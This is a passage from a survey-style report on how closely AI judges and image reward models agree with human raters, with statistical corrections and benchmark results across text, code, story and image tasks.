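For ratings, the corresponding result is the attenuation formula, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

r_observed = r_true · √(R_human · R_judge)

Here r_true is the correlation there would be without noise, and each R is a *reliability*, the correlation between two independent measurements of the same items. For human ratings, R is the correlation between two interchangeable raters. If the judge always repeats its own scores, R_judge is 1, and the highest correlation it can reach with one person is √R_human. Averaging k raters raises their reliability to

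R_k = kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]

In the German law benchmark *BenGER*, the AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of three graders, which had a reliability of 0.84. The limit for such a correlation is the square root of the reliability, 0.92 here, though *BenGER* calls the reliability itself the ceiling for judge–human agreement. Dividing 0.76 by 0.92 gives an estimated correlation of 0.83 with the average of an unlimited panel. A single grader, with a reliability of 0.63, would have a correlation of √0.63 = 0.79 with that average, so the judge did about as well as one grader would. The comparison is rough because it rests on 30 answers and because *BenGER*'s reliability figures, unlike correlations, are affected by some graders being harsher than others.

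Correcting for noise makes almost no difference when people agree closely. In Tiwari's study, the raters' scores correlated at 0.97 with one another, so the limit for a judge is 0.98 or higher. Human disagreement therefore explains almost none of the two small judges' shortfall.

When R_human is low, the correction can make a judge look much too good. If R_human is 0.1, the formula divides the observed correlation by 0.32, which roughly triples any sampling error and can give a result above 1. The formula also assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the raters' errors, so it overcorrects when the judge shares the raters' biases.

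### Giving the judge and the person the same target

Many studies measure how well a judge agrees with the majority or average of several people, then compare that with how well two individuals agree. This favors the judge. If each voter is right 75% of the time (v = 0.75), the majority of three voters is right 84% of the time. A judge that is right only 70% of the time will agree with that majority on 64% of pairs, while two voters agree with each other on 62.5%. The judge appears to exceed the limit set by human agreement, even though it makes more mistakes than a typical person.

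Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured this effect on answers in eight Indian languages, with three people scoring each answer. On a rubric with a checkable answer, the judges' average correlation with individual raters was 0.418, below the 0.474 between the raters. It rose to 0.519 when the judges were compared with the average of all three raters. The attenuation formula predicts 0.519 from the other two correlations, so the entire increase came from the less noisy target.

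To solve this, they hold out one rater and score both that rater and the judge against the average of the other two. The held-out rater's correlation with that average was about 0.55, and the judges' was about 0.49.

Unmatched comparisons are still common. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), AI judges had kappas of 0.77 to 0.84 with the combined labels of five experts, which the paper compares with kappas between pairs of experts. It also reports the judge's kappa with each expert, from 0.66 to 0.88, and this fairer comparison supports the same conclusion. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the judge agreed with the human majority 72% of the time, which the paper compares with 56% agreement between pairs of people. The paper also reports a matched test in which one annotator was removed. In 84.1% of comparisons, the judge agreed with the remaining annotators at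 least as often as the removed person did. That figure counts ties in the judge's favour, but the judge seems to have done well on both measures.

### Is an AI judge just one more annotator?

If a judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other, and has trouble with the same items they do, one could treat it as another labeler. Nakamura and colleagues make the most detailed case for this view. They took classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text contains negative campaigning, and drew 100 texts from each study. The three authors, all Ph.D. students, and 13 language models labeled the texts using the same written rules.

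In the seven studies where the people agreed most, their average alpha with one another was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an alpha with them of 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven studies, the people's alpha was 0.28, and the same models had alphas with them of 0.29 to 0.44. Crowd workers agreed with the three coders less than the models did.

The models also had trouble with the texts that people disagreed about. In the higher-agreement studies, the models matched the third coder 89% of the time on average when the other two coders agreed, and 66% when they disagreed. The published figures imply that the third coder matched the other two about 92% of the time when those two agreed. This estimate uses the fact that, with yes/no labels, if each pair of the three coders agrees on a share P of the texts, all three agree on (3P − 1)/2 of them. In the lower-agreement studies,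 the match rate when two coders agreed was about 81% for both the models and the third coder.

This is strong evidence for these tasks, with some qualifications. The coders had no training or practice rounds, so a professional team would probably have set a higher standard. GPT-5.5 helped write the rules from the published articles, so the rules might have suited the models. However, the main findings held on three further papers with their original, more detailed rules.

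Other studies with explicit criteria had similar results. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and an AI judge decided whether chatbot responses broke a given rule. The judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. Half of the judges that Han and colleagues tested agreed with experts at least as well as the experts agreed with one another. These results may not apply to choosing the better of two chatbot answers, which depends more on taste.

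Elangovan and colleagues object that an overall score can hide a judge's failures on items where people are certain. They used MNLI, a dataset in which five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They used Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge and did not tune their prompts for it.

| Human labels | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha between judge and human majority |
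|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The judge appears to match people overall because it scores higher than they do on items that divide them, where it has the easier target of the majority, and lower on items where they are unanimous. Elangovan and colleagues show with simulated data that even random labels can look good in this way. When two people disagree on a yes/no question, any third label must match one of them. For the same reason, *AltRA-Test* (2026) warns that a judge answering at random can pass its test for replacing an annotator when human agreement is below 0.1.

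However, the table overstates the judge's shortfall. The 1.00 in the first row is true by construction, because the row includes only items on which all five people agreed. A sixth person would not have matched them every time. A fairer test is to hold out one of the five people and look at the items on which the other four agree. The held-out person is the dissenter in one-fifth of the four-to-one splits, so the shares in the table imply that this person agrees with the other four about 92% of the time. The judge agrees with the four about 88% of the time. On SNLI, a similar dataset, the same calculation gives 91% for the held-out person and 80% for the judge. Elangovan and colleagues are therefore right that the overall score hides a gap, but the gap is small on the first dataset and large on SNLI.

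Even a majority vote among five annotators can be unreliable on contested items. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) cites an earlier project that collected 100 labels per item for selected examples from SNLI and MNLI. The most common of these labels differed from the original majority label for 25% of the SNLI examples and 32% of the MNLI examples.

A panel of annotators shows how divided people are, as well as what the majority thinks. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) asked models to predict the share of annotators who would apply a label. If that share is p, the variance of the labels is p(1 − p), which is highest when people split evenly. The paper tested whether the predicted variance rose and fell with the real variance, and how far the predicted shares were from the real ones. The models did poorly. Models trained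 to reason on problems with checkable answers were generally better at other tasks but worse at predicting disagreement.

Preference data give a similar result. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the spread of a judge's possible scores with the spread of human judgements and found a correlation that was weak at best on 961 comparisons from MT-Bench. On a second dataset, the correlation was weak for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and absent for complexity and verbosity. The spread of human labels may be even harder to match when images are involved. Every model tested in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) matched it less closely when people judged a sentence against a picture than against another sentence.

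These results seem to conflict with Nakamura's finding that models disagree with each other on the texts that divide people. But disagreement among 13 models may carry information that one model's own uncertainty lacks. It is also easier to recognize that people disagree on a question than to predict that they will split 70–30. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models were less certain on the questions that divided three human annotators, which suggests that a single model can at least recognize disagreement.

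Training can bring a judge's predicted ratings closer to the actual spread of human ratings. Lyu and colleagues measured the distance between the two on 14 benchmarks, using a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.83 (the maximum). A small unmodified judge, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 0.565. They then trained a small correction to its internal activations, using individual people's labels instead of averages. This reduced the distance to 0.352 and raised the judge's rank correlation with average human scores from 0.45 to 0.58.

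## Measured agreement on text

AI judges match people closely on some kinds of text and do little better than guessing on others. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) documented this spread for the models of that year. Its benchmark, JUDGE-BENCH, combines 20 datasets that people had already labeled, with more than 70,000 items in all. Eleven models labeled the same items, using the human labelers' instructions where available.

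GPT-4o had the highest average rank correlation on graded ratings, at 0.50. On categories it shared the highest average kappa, 0.28, with the open model Llama-3.1-70B. If the scores follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.50 means putting about 67% of pairs in the order people do. A kappa of 0.28 corresponds to 64% agreement on a yes/no question where both answers are equally common. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

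| Task | Statistic | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of recipes | rho | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Factual consistency of summaries | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| English–German translations from 2020 | rho | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Quality of news summaries | rho | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Replies in conversations on a set topic | rho | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

The last column shows how well a single labeler agreed with the group's combined labels. On recipes, GPT-4o came closer to the combined ratings than a single labeler did, even though the labeler's own rating apparently counts toward them. On news summaries and factual consistency, it nearly matched a single labeler. On conversations it was far behind, so how hard a task is for people doesn't fully explain the pattern.

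The safety result is harder to interpret. Some models refused to label sensitive items or gave an explanation instead of a verdict, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each unusable answer with a random one. But random answers pull kappa toward zero and would not normally push it as low as −0.24. GPT-4o's verdicts on these conversations tended to go against people's, and people agreed only weakly with one another.

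Changing the prompt did not consistently raise agreement with the human labels, whether by asking the models to reason step by step, giving them examples or rewording the instructions.

### Newer judges

Since 2024, judges have become much better at recognizing correct answers, but hardly any better at predicting which answer people prefer. Norman and colleagues tested their 21 judges on both. In MT-Bench, the labels are experts' preferences between two chatbot answers. In JudgeBench (unrelated to JUDGE-BENCH), the labels identify the objectively correct answer in each of 350 pairs. The table shows the share of labels that each of four judges matched, excluding MT-Bench comparisons that people called a tie.

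| Judge | Released | MT-Bench (preference) | JudgeBench (correctness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 83.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 95.6% |

All 21 judges scored between 79% and 85% on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences. Their scores ranged more widely, from 65% to 96%, on JudgeBench, which measures whether they pick the correct answer. In two years, OpenAI's models gained 14.5 percentage points on correctness and 0.4 on preference. A high score on one test is also a poor guide to the score on the other. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the 20th-highest on JudgeBench.

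The plateau on MT-Bench may come from noise in the human labels, which no judge can predict, or from preferences that the judges share with each other but not with people, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

The newest judges in this comparison date from March 2026. *EUDAIMONIA* tested chatbots released as late as September 2026, but the judges it checked against people were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, all from February or March. If the trend has continued, judges built on late-2026 models will catch more wrong answers but won't predict people's preferences much better. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of GPT-5.4 and six other models, so the table may understate what those models can do.

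### Code, stories and public opinion

Preferences are especially hard to predict when they come from people doing their own work. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and reward models on programmers' choices between two AI suggestions. For code completion, an editor plug-in offered two ways to fill a gap in a file the programmer was working on. For code editing, programmers highlighted a passage, described the change they wanted and picked one of two results. The remaining choices came from coding questions on a public site where people vote between two chatbots.

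According to the paper, the best judges beat chance by only 6 to 18 percentage points on stable verdicts, which are those that stayed the same when the two suggestions swapped places. The paper also gives each judge's accuracy over all pairs, which apparently counts unstable verdicts as wrong, since some judges score as low as 19%. If so, dividing this accuracy by the accuracy on stable verdicts gives the share of verdicts that were stable. That share is 82% (55.6 / 68.1) for Claude Sonnet 4 on code completion. For Atla Selene 1, a model trained specifically for judging, it is only 36% on coding chat, where its stable verdicts were the most accurate of any judge's.

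A developer who needs a verdict on every pair can't throw the unstable ones away. The second row of this table settles them by a coin toss:

| Matches the programmer's choice | Code completion | Code editing | Coding chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge, stable verdicts only | 68% | 56% | 67% |
| Best judge, coin toss for the rest | 65% | 54% | 64% |
| Majority of human annotators | 83% | 67% | 70% |

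The human figures come from only 30 examples per setting. For coding chat, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 83%, and the best judge's score falls well within it. The human advantage looks convincing only for code completion. In code editing, the annotators disagreed with a third of the programmers' choices, presumably because they didn't know the rest of the project or what the programmer was trying to do.

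Mittal and colleagues also examined why judges and programmers disagreed. They had a language model mark which suggestion in each pair did better on criteria such as clarity and error handling. They then fitted one statistical model to the programmers' choices and one to each judge's, and compared the weight of each criterion. Eight criteria had clearly different weights. In chat, judges preferred longer explanations of the code and people preferred shorter ones. In code completion, judges gave more weight than programmers did to whether the code worked logically and less to whether it was clear. These weights depend on how accurately the language model marked the criteria.

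Reported agreement is higher for creative writing than for code, although creative writing might seem harder to judge. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people respond to writing prompts, with the label showing which story got more upvotes. The team removed stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with similar totals. They kept a pair only if the winner was posted later, so that it hadn't won by being visible for longer. Because the longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, the team removed more pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

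On 2,480 test pairs, the best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the text humans preferred 73% of the time. Much smaller reward models trained on 43,827 similar pairs reached 78%. Training one of these models to write out its reasoning before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%. A reward model trained on about a million loosely filtered pairs did worse than one trained on the smaller, more strictly filtered set, so label quality mattered more than quantity.

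The 78% agreement did not carry over to new AI-written stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used the reward model to select the best and worst for each prompt. Crowd workers preferred the higher-scoring story only 56.4% of the time. If the model's scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 64 stories are about 4.7 standard deviations apart, so even a weak correlation with readers' tastes should have produced a clear preference. Under the earlier conversion table's assumptions, 56.4% implies a correlation of only about 0.05 with an individual reader. Crowd workers may want different things from Reddit voters, or the AI stories may have differed little in quality. Either way, the 78% applies to human-written stories with a clear winner, judged by the community that supplied the training labels.

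Prompted judges also did poorly on summaries of public opinion. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on a public question and then rated an AI-written summary of others' opinions. They rated how well it represented their own view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. They also compared it with a second summary. AI judges saw the same opinions and summaries and answered the same questions. Their correlations with people's answers never exceeded 0.4, which is equivalent to putting about 64% of pairs in the same order as people did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge on average, had a correlation of about 0.20, or 57% of pairs.

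Only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary, so we don't know how well a second person with the same opinion would have agreed. But noisy labels can't be the whole explanation, because a small model trained on 3,600 of the annotations reached a correlation of about 0.48 on the rest. A scorer can therefore predict the labels at least that well. The trained model's result is only roughly comparable, because its test put ratings and comparisons on a single scale.

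The trained model did better at ranking whole systems. Its ranking of the five AI models that wrote the summaries had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the human ranking. With only five models, though, a random ranking would do at least that well about one time in nine.

### Judging against written criteria

Agreement is usually higher when people and the judge apply the same specific rule. *EUDAIMONIA* has nine rules for how a chatbot should behave socially, such as not claiming to have a body or a home and not praising the user excessively. In a check of 90 responses, the kappa between Claude Opus 4.6 and individual annotators was 0.71, and the kappa between annotators was 0.76. A second check used 20 new responses for each rule. The table gives kappas for four of the rules and for all nine together.

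| Did the chatbot break the rule? | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing personal details | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Expressing emotions | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Flattering the user | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Prolonging the conversation | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| All nine rules | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

The individual kappas are imprecise because each rule had only 20 responses, but the differences are large. It is plain from the text whether a chatbot claims to have a childhood, but judging whether its praise is excessive requires deciding what the user's message deserved. People had little trouble agreeing about excessive praise, and all three judges did much worse than people did.

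The wording of the rules also favored one judge, because the researchers revised it until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their own reading. With the same wording, GPT-5.4 flagged 79% of responses for prolonging the conversation, while Opus flagged 49%. A developer who switches judges therefore needs to check the new one against people, even if the rubric stays the same. The choice of judge mattered less for comparing chatbots, since all three judges ranked them in nearly the same order. Their rank correlations were at least 0.96, though this measures only how well the judges agree with each other.

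The judges mentioned earlier that checked scientific laws and coding agents' file reading also had explicit criteria and did well, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.85.

Even a yes/no criterion can produce disagreement if people interpret it differently. Gehrmann gave several AI judges the instructions that human raters had followed in SEAHORSE, a large collection of verdicts on summaries. The judges decided whether each of 7,793 summaries was attributable to its source article, and they matched the human verdict 70% to 74% of the time. Pairs of human raters had agreed 73% of the time, so the judges agreed with a human rater about as often as another person did.

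A metric trained on SEAHORSE verdicts still did better. Its correlation with the human verdicts was 0.59, while no prompted judge, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, exceeded 0.50. By the formula in the previous section, a perfect judge would match these raters about 84% of the time if all the summaries are equally hard to judge, so there was room to do better than a second person. The trained metric had probably learned how these raters applied the instructions, which the instructions didn't fully convey. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, so they seem to share an interpretation that differs from the raters'.

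In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write research plans, then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare its plans with those of the untrained version. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 research goals, with 45 minutes set aside for each judgement. GPT-5-Thinking chose the same plan as the majority of experts 75% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the majority 74% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.27. Claude 4 Sonnet matched the majority 50% of the time, with a kappa of 0.08.

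The kappas are more informative than the percentages here. Experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their judgements, so a judge that always picked that plan would match an individual expert 70% of the time. The samples are also small, so each percentage has a margin of error of about 9 or 10 points.

Each research goal also came with ten specific requirements. One goal, for example, was a system for improving the documentation of software tools, and one requirement was that it run without manual intervention. Judges agreed with the experts less on these requirements than on overall preference, though specific requirements should be easier to agree on. They matched the experts' majority on only 39% to 59% of the requirements, with kappas between 0.10 and 0.25.

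Most of this disagreement arose because GPT-5-Thinking was stricter than the experts. On the trained model's plans, it agreed with 95% of the experts' failing verdicts but only 29% of their passing ones. Combined with its overall agreement of 40%, these figures imply that the experts passed about 84% of the requirements and GPT-5-Thinking about 25%. With pass rates that far apart, the two could have agreed on at most 41% of the requirements, even if the experts had passed every requirement that GPT-5-Thinking passed.

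Goel and colleagues think the cause is requirements that a plan only partly meets. Their experts generally passed a requirement if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. But they prompted the judge to fail a requirement if the relevant part of the plan had any of seven faults, including vagueness, weak justification and unnecessary cost. A written criterion therefore produces high agreement only if the humans and the judge also know how strictly to apply it.

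### What separates high agreement from low

The next table gives the main results as pairwise accuracy, where guessing scores 50%, under the same assumptions as the earlier conversion table.

| Task | Judge | Reported result | On the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for chatbot behavior | Claude Opus 4.6 | kappa 0.65 to 0.71 | 83–86% |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 21 judges | 79–85% | 79–85% |
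| Reddit stories | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 73% |
| Attribution of summaries | Several judges | 70–74% | 70–74% |
| Research plans, overall preference | GPT-5-Thinking | kappa 0.44 | 72% |
| Graded ratings in JUDGE-BENCH | GPT-4o | rho 0.50 | 67% |
| Code completion | Best of 13 | 65% | 65% |
| Opinion summaries | Best prompted judges | rho below 0.4 | below 64% |
| Code editing | Best of 13 | 54% | 54% |

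Clear criteria explain some of this order, but MT-Bench has no detailed rubric and still comes second. The labeler's expertise may also matter. In JUDGE-BENCH, every model's graded ratings correlated better with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts rely more on surface features, which language models also pick up easily, but they call this speculative. The two groups mostly labeled different datasets, so the experts may simply have had harder tasks.

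Expertise can't be the full explanation either, because the MT-Bench labelers were also experts. Knowledge that the labeler has and the judge lacks may matter more. The programmers in the code study knew their own projects, and the machine-learning experts had a sense of which plans a graduate student could carry out. A person comparing two general chatbot answers has less of this knowledge.

Agreement may also depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the text. All the models in JUDGE-BENCH agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-written text, which Bavaresco and colleagues see as a sign that models favor machine writing. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between experts and non-experts. The human-written items often came with questions about grammar or toxicity, while the machine-written ones came with questions about how well a system had done its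 task.

Arena (2026), which runs a public leaderboard based on people's votes between AI models, reported in September that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. If this is a relative increase, a judge whose answers people choose in 40% of comparisons would choose them in 68%. Such a judge can agree well with people on other models' answers and still be a poor choice for comparing itself with a rival.

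Agreement also depends on how far apart the two outputs are in quality. On RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is already marked as better, the judges that Norman and colleagues tested scored 83% to 96%, well above their MT-Bench scores. The story benchmark left out pairs with similar numbers of upvotes, which probably raised its scores too. How similar the two texts look is a poor guide to agreement. In the code study, the two suggestions typically differed by 5 lines for completion, 9 for editing and 123 for chat, but the best judges did about equally well on completion and chat.

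Finally, agreement scores depend on how many people contributed to each label. The code and opinion studies compared judges with a single person's choice, so even an excellent judge would have scored well below 100%. The winning stories had at least 14 upvotes each and usually reflect the taste of many readers. A score of 73% is therefore less impressive on the stories than on the attribution of summaries, where a second human rater also scored only 73%.

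## Measured agreement on images

On difficult pairs of recent images, good AI judges pick the image people preferred about three times in four, while several reward models built for images barely beat guessing. Agreement is higher when the model answers a specific yes/no question, such as whether a jacket is the same color as in a reference photo.

### How image scorers work

Many image scorers start from CLIP, a model that turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers that are close together when the text describes the image. CLIPScore uses that closeness as its score and involves no human preferences. PickScore and HPSv2 are versions of CLIP trained further on people's choices between images, and ImageReward is a version of a similar model, BLIP, trained the same way. HPSv3 and other newer reward models start from larger vision-language models.

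The people who labeled the training images followed different instructions for each scorer, as Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) describe in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*. PickScore's labelers clicked the image they personally preferred. ImageReward's labelers ranked images by match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness. HPSv2's labelers considered personal taste, match to the prompt and image quality together. Quality took precedence over the match, according to Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *Bias at the End of the Score*. A scorer can therefore reproduce its own labels well and still disagree with people who were given other instructions.

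Question-answering scorers measure how well an image matches its prompt, not whether people like how it looks. In *TIFA* (2023), a language model turns the prompt into questions, and a second model answers them from the image. On 800 images, the best version had a rank correlation of 0.60 with people's ratings of how faithful the image was to the prompt, higher than any earlier metric in the comparison. VQAScore is the probability that a model answers "Yes" when asked only whether the image shows what the prompt describes.

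The GenEval detector described earlier also ignores beauty, because Ghosh and colleagues wanted a list of exact errors. A preference model combines beauty, realism and match to the prompt in one number. A developer can prompt a general vision-language model to do either job.

### Choosing the better image

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) tested both prompted judges and reward models. Its benchmark, MMRB2, has 1,000 pairs of outputs for each of four tasks: making images from text, editing images, producing text and images together (as in an illustrated guide), and reasoning about images. Judges compared every pair in both orders, so a judge that always picks the first output scores 50%.

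| Judge | Text to image | Editing | Text with images | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% |

The specialized scorers did worse than most of these judges on text to image:

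| Scorer | Built on | Trained on human preferences | Text to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | No | 51.0% |
| ImageReward | BLIP | Yes | 54.0% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | Yes | 54.7% |
| PickScore | CLIP | Yes | 58.6% |
| Simple prompting | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 50.4% |
| VQAScore | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 58.3% |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes | 60.2% |

Training on human preferences seems to help a small model, but other methods can help too. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, simple prompting scored 50%, VQAScore scored 58% without preference training, and the preference-trained HPSv3 scored 60%. A much stronger general model scores higher than all three with only a prompt. Hu and colleagues suggest that many of the reward models were trained on images from older generators and do poorly on images from newer ones.

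All these scores depend heavily on which pairs the benchmark kept. For the first three tasks, nine AI judges compared each pair in both orders, and the team dropped every pair on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair. The team dropped pairs whose ratings differed widely or averaged close to the middle of the scale, and pairs on which the vote was tied. This left about half of the 5,900 pairs that people had rated, and the annotators agreed with one another on 95.6% of those.

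The first filter lowers the judges' scores because it removes pairs they would mostly have got right. For example, if it removed half of all pairs, a judge that would have been right on 95% of those and scores 75% on the rest would have scored 85% on the full set. The second filter raises human agreement and probably the judges' scores too, since no judge can reliably predict a choice that people find arbitrary. The annotation company also had reviewers re-examine disagreements and correct some labels, so the 95.6% doesn't come from fully independent judgements. The gap between judges and people would probably be smaller on an unfiltered sample.

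People nearly all agree on the surviving pairs, so noise in the human labels can't explain why the best judge still misses one in four of them. Such noise might, however, explain why judges stopped improving on MT-Bench.

The first filter also makes the judges harder to compare. GPT-5 was one of the nine judges used for filtering, and Gemini 3 Pro was not. The filter removed many pairs that GPT-5 would have judged correctly along with the others, which may exaggerate Gemini 3 Pro's lead of only 1 to 4 percentage points on the three filtered tasks. Gemini 3 Pro does seem to be the better judge on reasoning, where it leads by 9 points and Hu and colleagues describe no such filter.

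For the five best judges on each of the three generation tasks, agreement with human labels was about 5 to 13 points lower when both outputs came from the same model. On text to image, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 79.7% to 70.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B from 71.0% to 59.1%. By the earlier conversion table, 59% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3.

The lower figure is the relevant one for training, where the scorer compares many outputs of a single model. Those outputs probably differ less in quality than outputs of different models. A judge comparing images from two models can also gain some accuracy by recognizing the better model's style, which doesn't help when both images come from the same model.

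On the reasoning task, judges favored answers that contained images. When one answer had an image and the other was text only, GPT-5 agreed with people 88% of the time if they preferred the answer with the image, but 39% of the time, which is worse than chance, if they preferred the text. Gemini 3 Pro had the same bias, with a smaller gap of 18 points. Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't remove errors like these. Taking the majority of nine verdicts raised average accuracy by only about 1 point for the GPT and Gemini models tested, and not at all for Qwen3-VL.

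Agreement also varied with the type of edit. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 85% of pairs for editing text in an image, but on only 69% of pairs for combining several images. Combined images may be harder to judge because their quality depends on many details at once, whereas misspelled words are easy to identify.

### Rankings and individual qualities

Agreement was far lower in *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (Ge, Luo and colleagues, 2025). Its benchmark, ECHO, uses prompts collected from social media posts about GPT-4o's image generator, including requests for a wrinkled receipt whose prices add up to $277.02 and a picture of how a bat sees the world. Five people ranked images from eight models for each of 200 prompts. AI judges scored each image separately, and the researchers turned the scores into rankings.

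| Judge | Kendall's tau with people | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.12 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.08 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.05 | 52% |

The last column follows from the earlier formula for tau. Qwen's result is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Some of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the raters, who all belonged to the research group. Three graduate students ranked the images similarly, while two undergraduates had noticeably different preferences. Ge and colleagues report a Kendall's W of 0.49, a measure of agreement among several rankings that runs from 0 to 1. For m raters, the average rank correlation between pairs is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which is about 0.36 for these five raters and corresponds to a tau of roughly 0.25. The judges' agreement was well below this, even though their target was the raters' consensus, which should be easier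 to match than one person's ranking.

The method also lowered the judges' measured agreement, because when a judge gave two images the same score, the researchers ordered them at random. If half the pairs were tied, for example, a tau of 0.23 on the other half would fall to about 0.12 overall. On the pairs they scored differently, the judges may therefore have agreed with the human labels more closely than these figures suggest, although a developer who needed a full ranking would still have had to break the ties.

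Ge and colleagues adopted this scoring method partly because it had agreed well with human judgments on MT-Bench. MT-Bench contains only text, so that agreement is weak support for using the method on images.

In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of images on a five-point scale, both overall and on six qualities such as style, anatomy and whether the right objects were present. GPT-4o's overall ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with the human ratings, but a kappa of only 0.18. PickScore's figures were similar, at 0.50 and 0.16.

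These scorers' correlations with people are modest, equivalent to ordering about 65% to 67% of pairs as people did, although Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude that the scorers align well with people overall. The kappas are lower partly because the scorer gets no credit for choosing "slightly better" when the person chose "much better". People did much better on both measures. When college students rated a subset of the images, their correlations with the AI researchers ranged from 0.75 to 0.88 across the categories, and their kappas ranged from 0.34 to 0.70.

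GPT-4o agreed with people most on whether the right objects were present, the only quality not strongly linked to their overall ratings. It agreed with them least on style and visual defects.

The team also created simpler tests of single qualities:

| Test | Human evaluator | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this body anatomically possible? | 78% | 52% | 52% |
| Are the objects in the stated positions? | 99% | 75% | 71% |
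| Is the image in the stated style? | 79% | 62% | 60% |

Half of the bodies in the anatomy test were normal and half distorted, so guessing would score about 50%, and both models scored close to that. They often rejected normal bodies in unusual poses, such as someone kicking a football. Training a small model specifically for the task raised accuracy only to 58%. These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, as they do on MMRB2.

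### When the images change

A scorer can also become less accurate because image generators improve while the scorer stays the same. Researchers call this *drift*. As early as 2023, *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* reported that automated measures didn't match human perception and were becoming outdated.

GenEval is the clearest candidate for drift. Its detector agreed with people on 83% of judgements in 2023, but GPT-5.5 recently overturned most of the GenEval rejections it checked for *EPIC*. In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues released a successor, GenEval 2, with "benchmark drift" in its subtitle. According to *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), GenEval uses the detector Mask2Former, while GenEval 2 uses the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B to answer a separate question about each element of the prompt. *DynEval* (2026)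 also criticizes GenEval's reliance on a detector, though it promotes a rival scorer.

Switching to a vision-language model doesn't remove the risk, since that model will also become outdated. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* therefore asks a second judge from another developer the same questions. This can reveal errors that only one judge makes, but not errors that both make.

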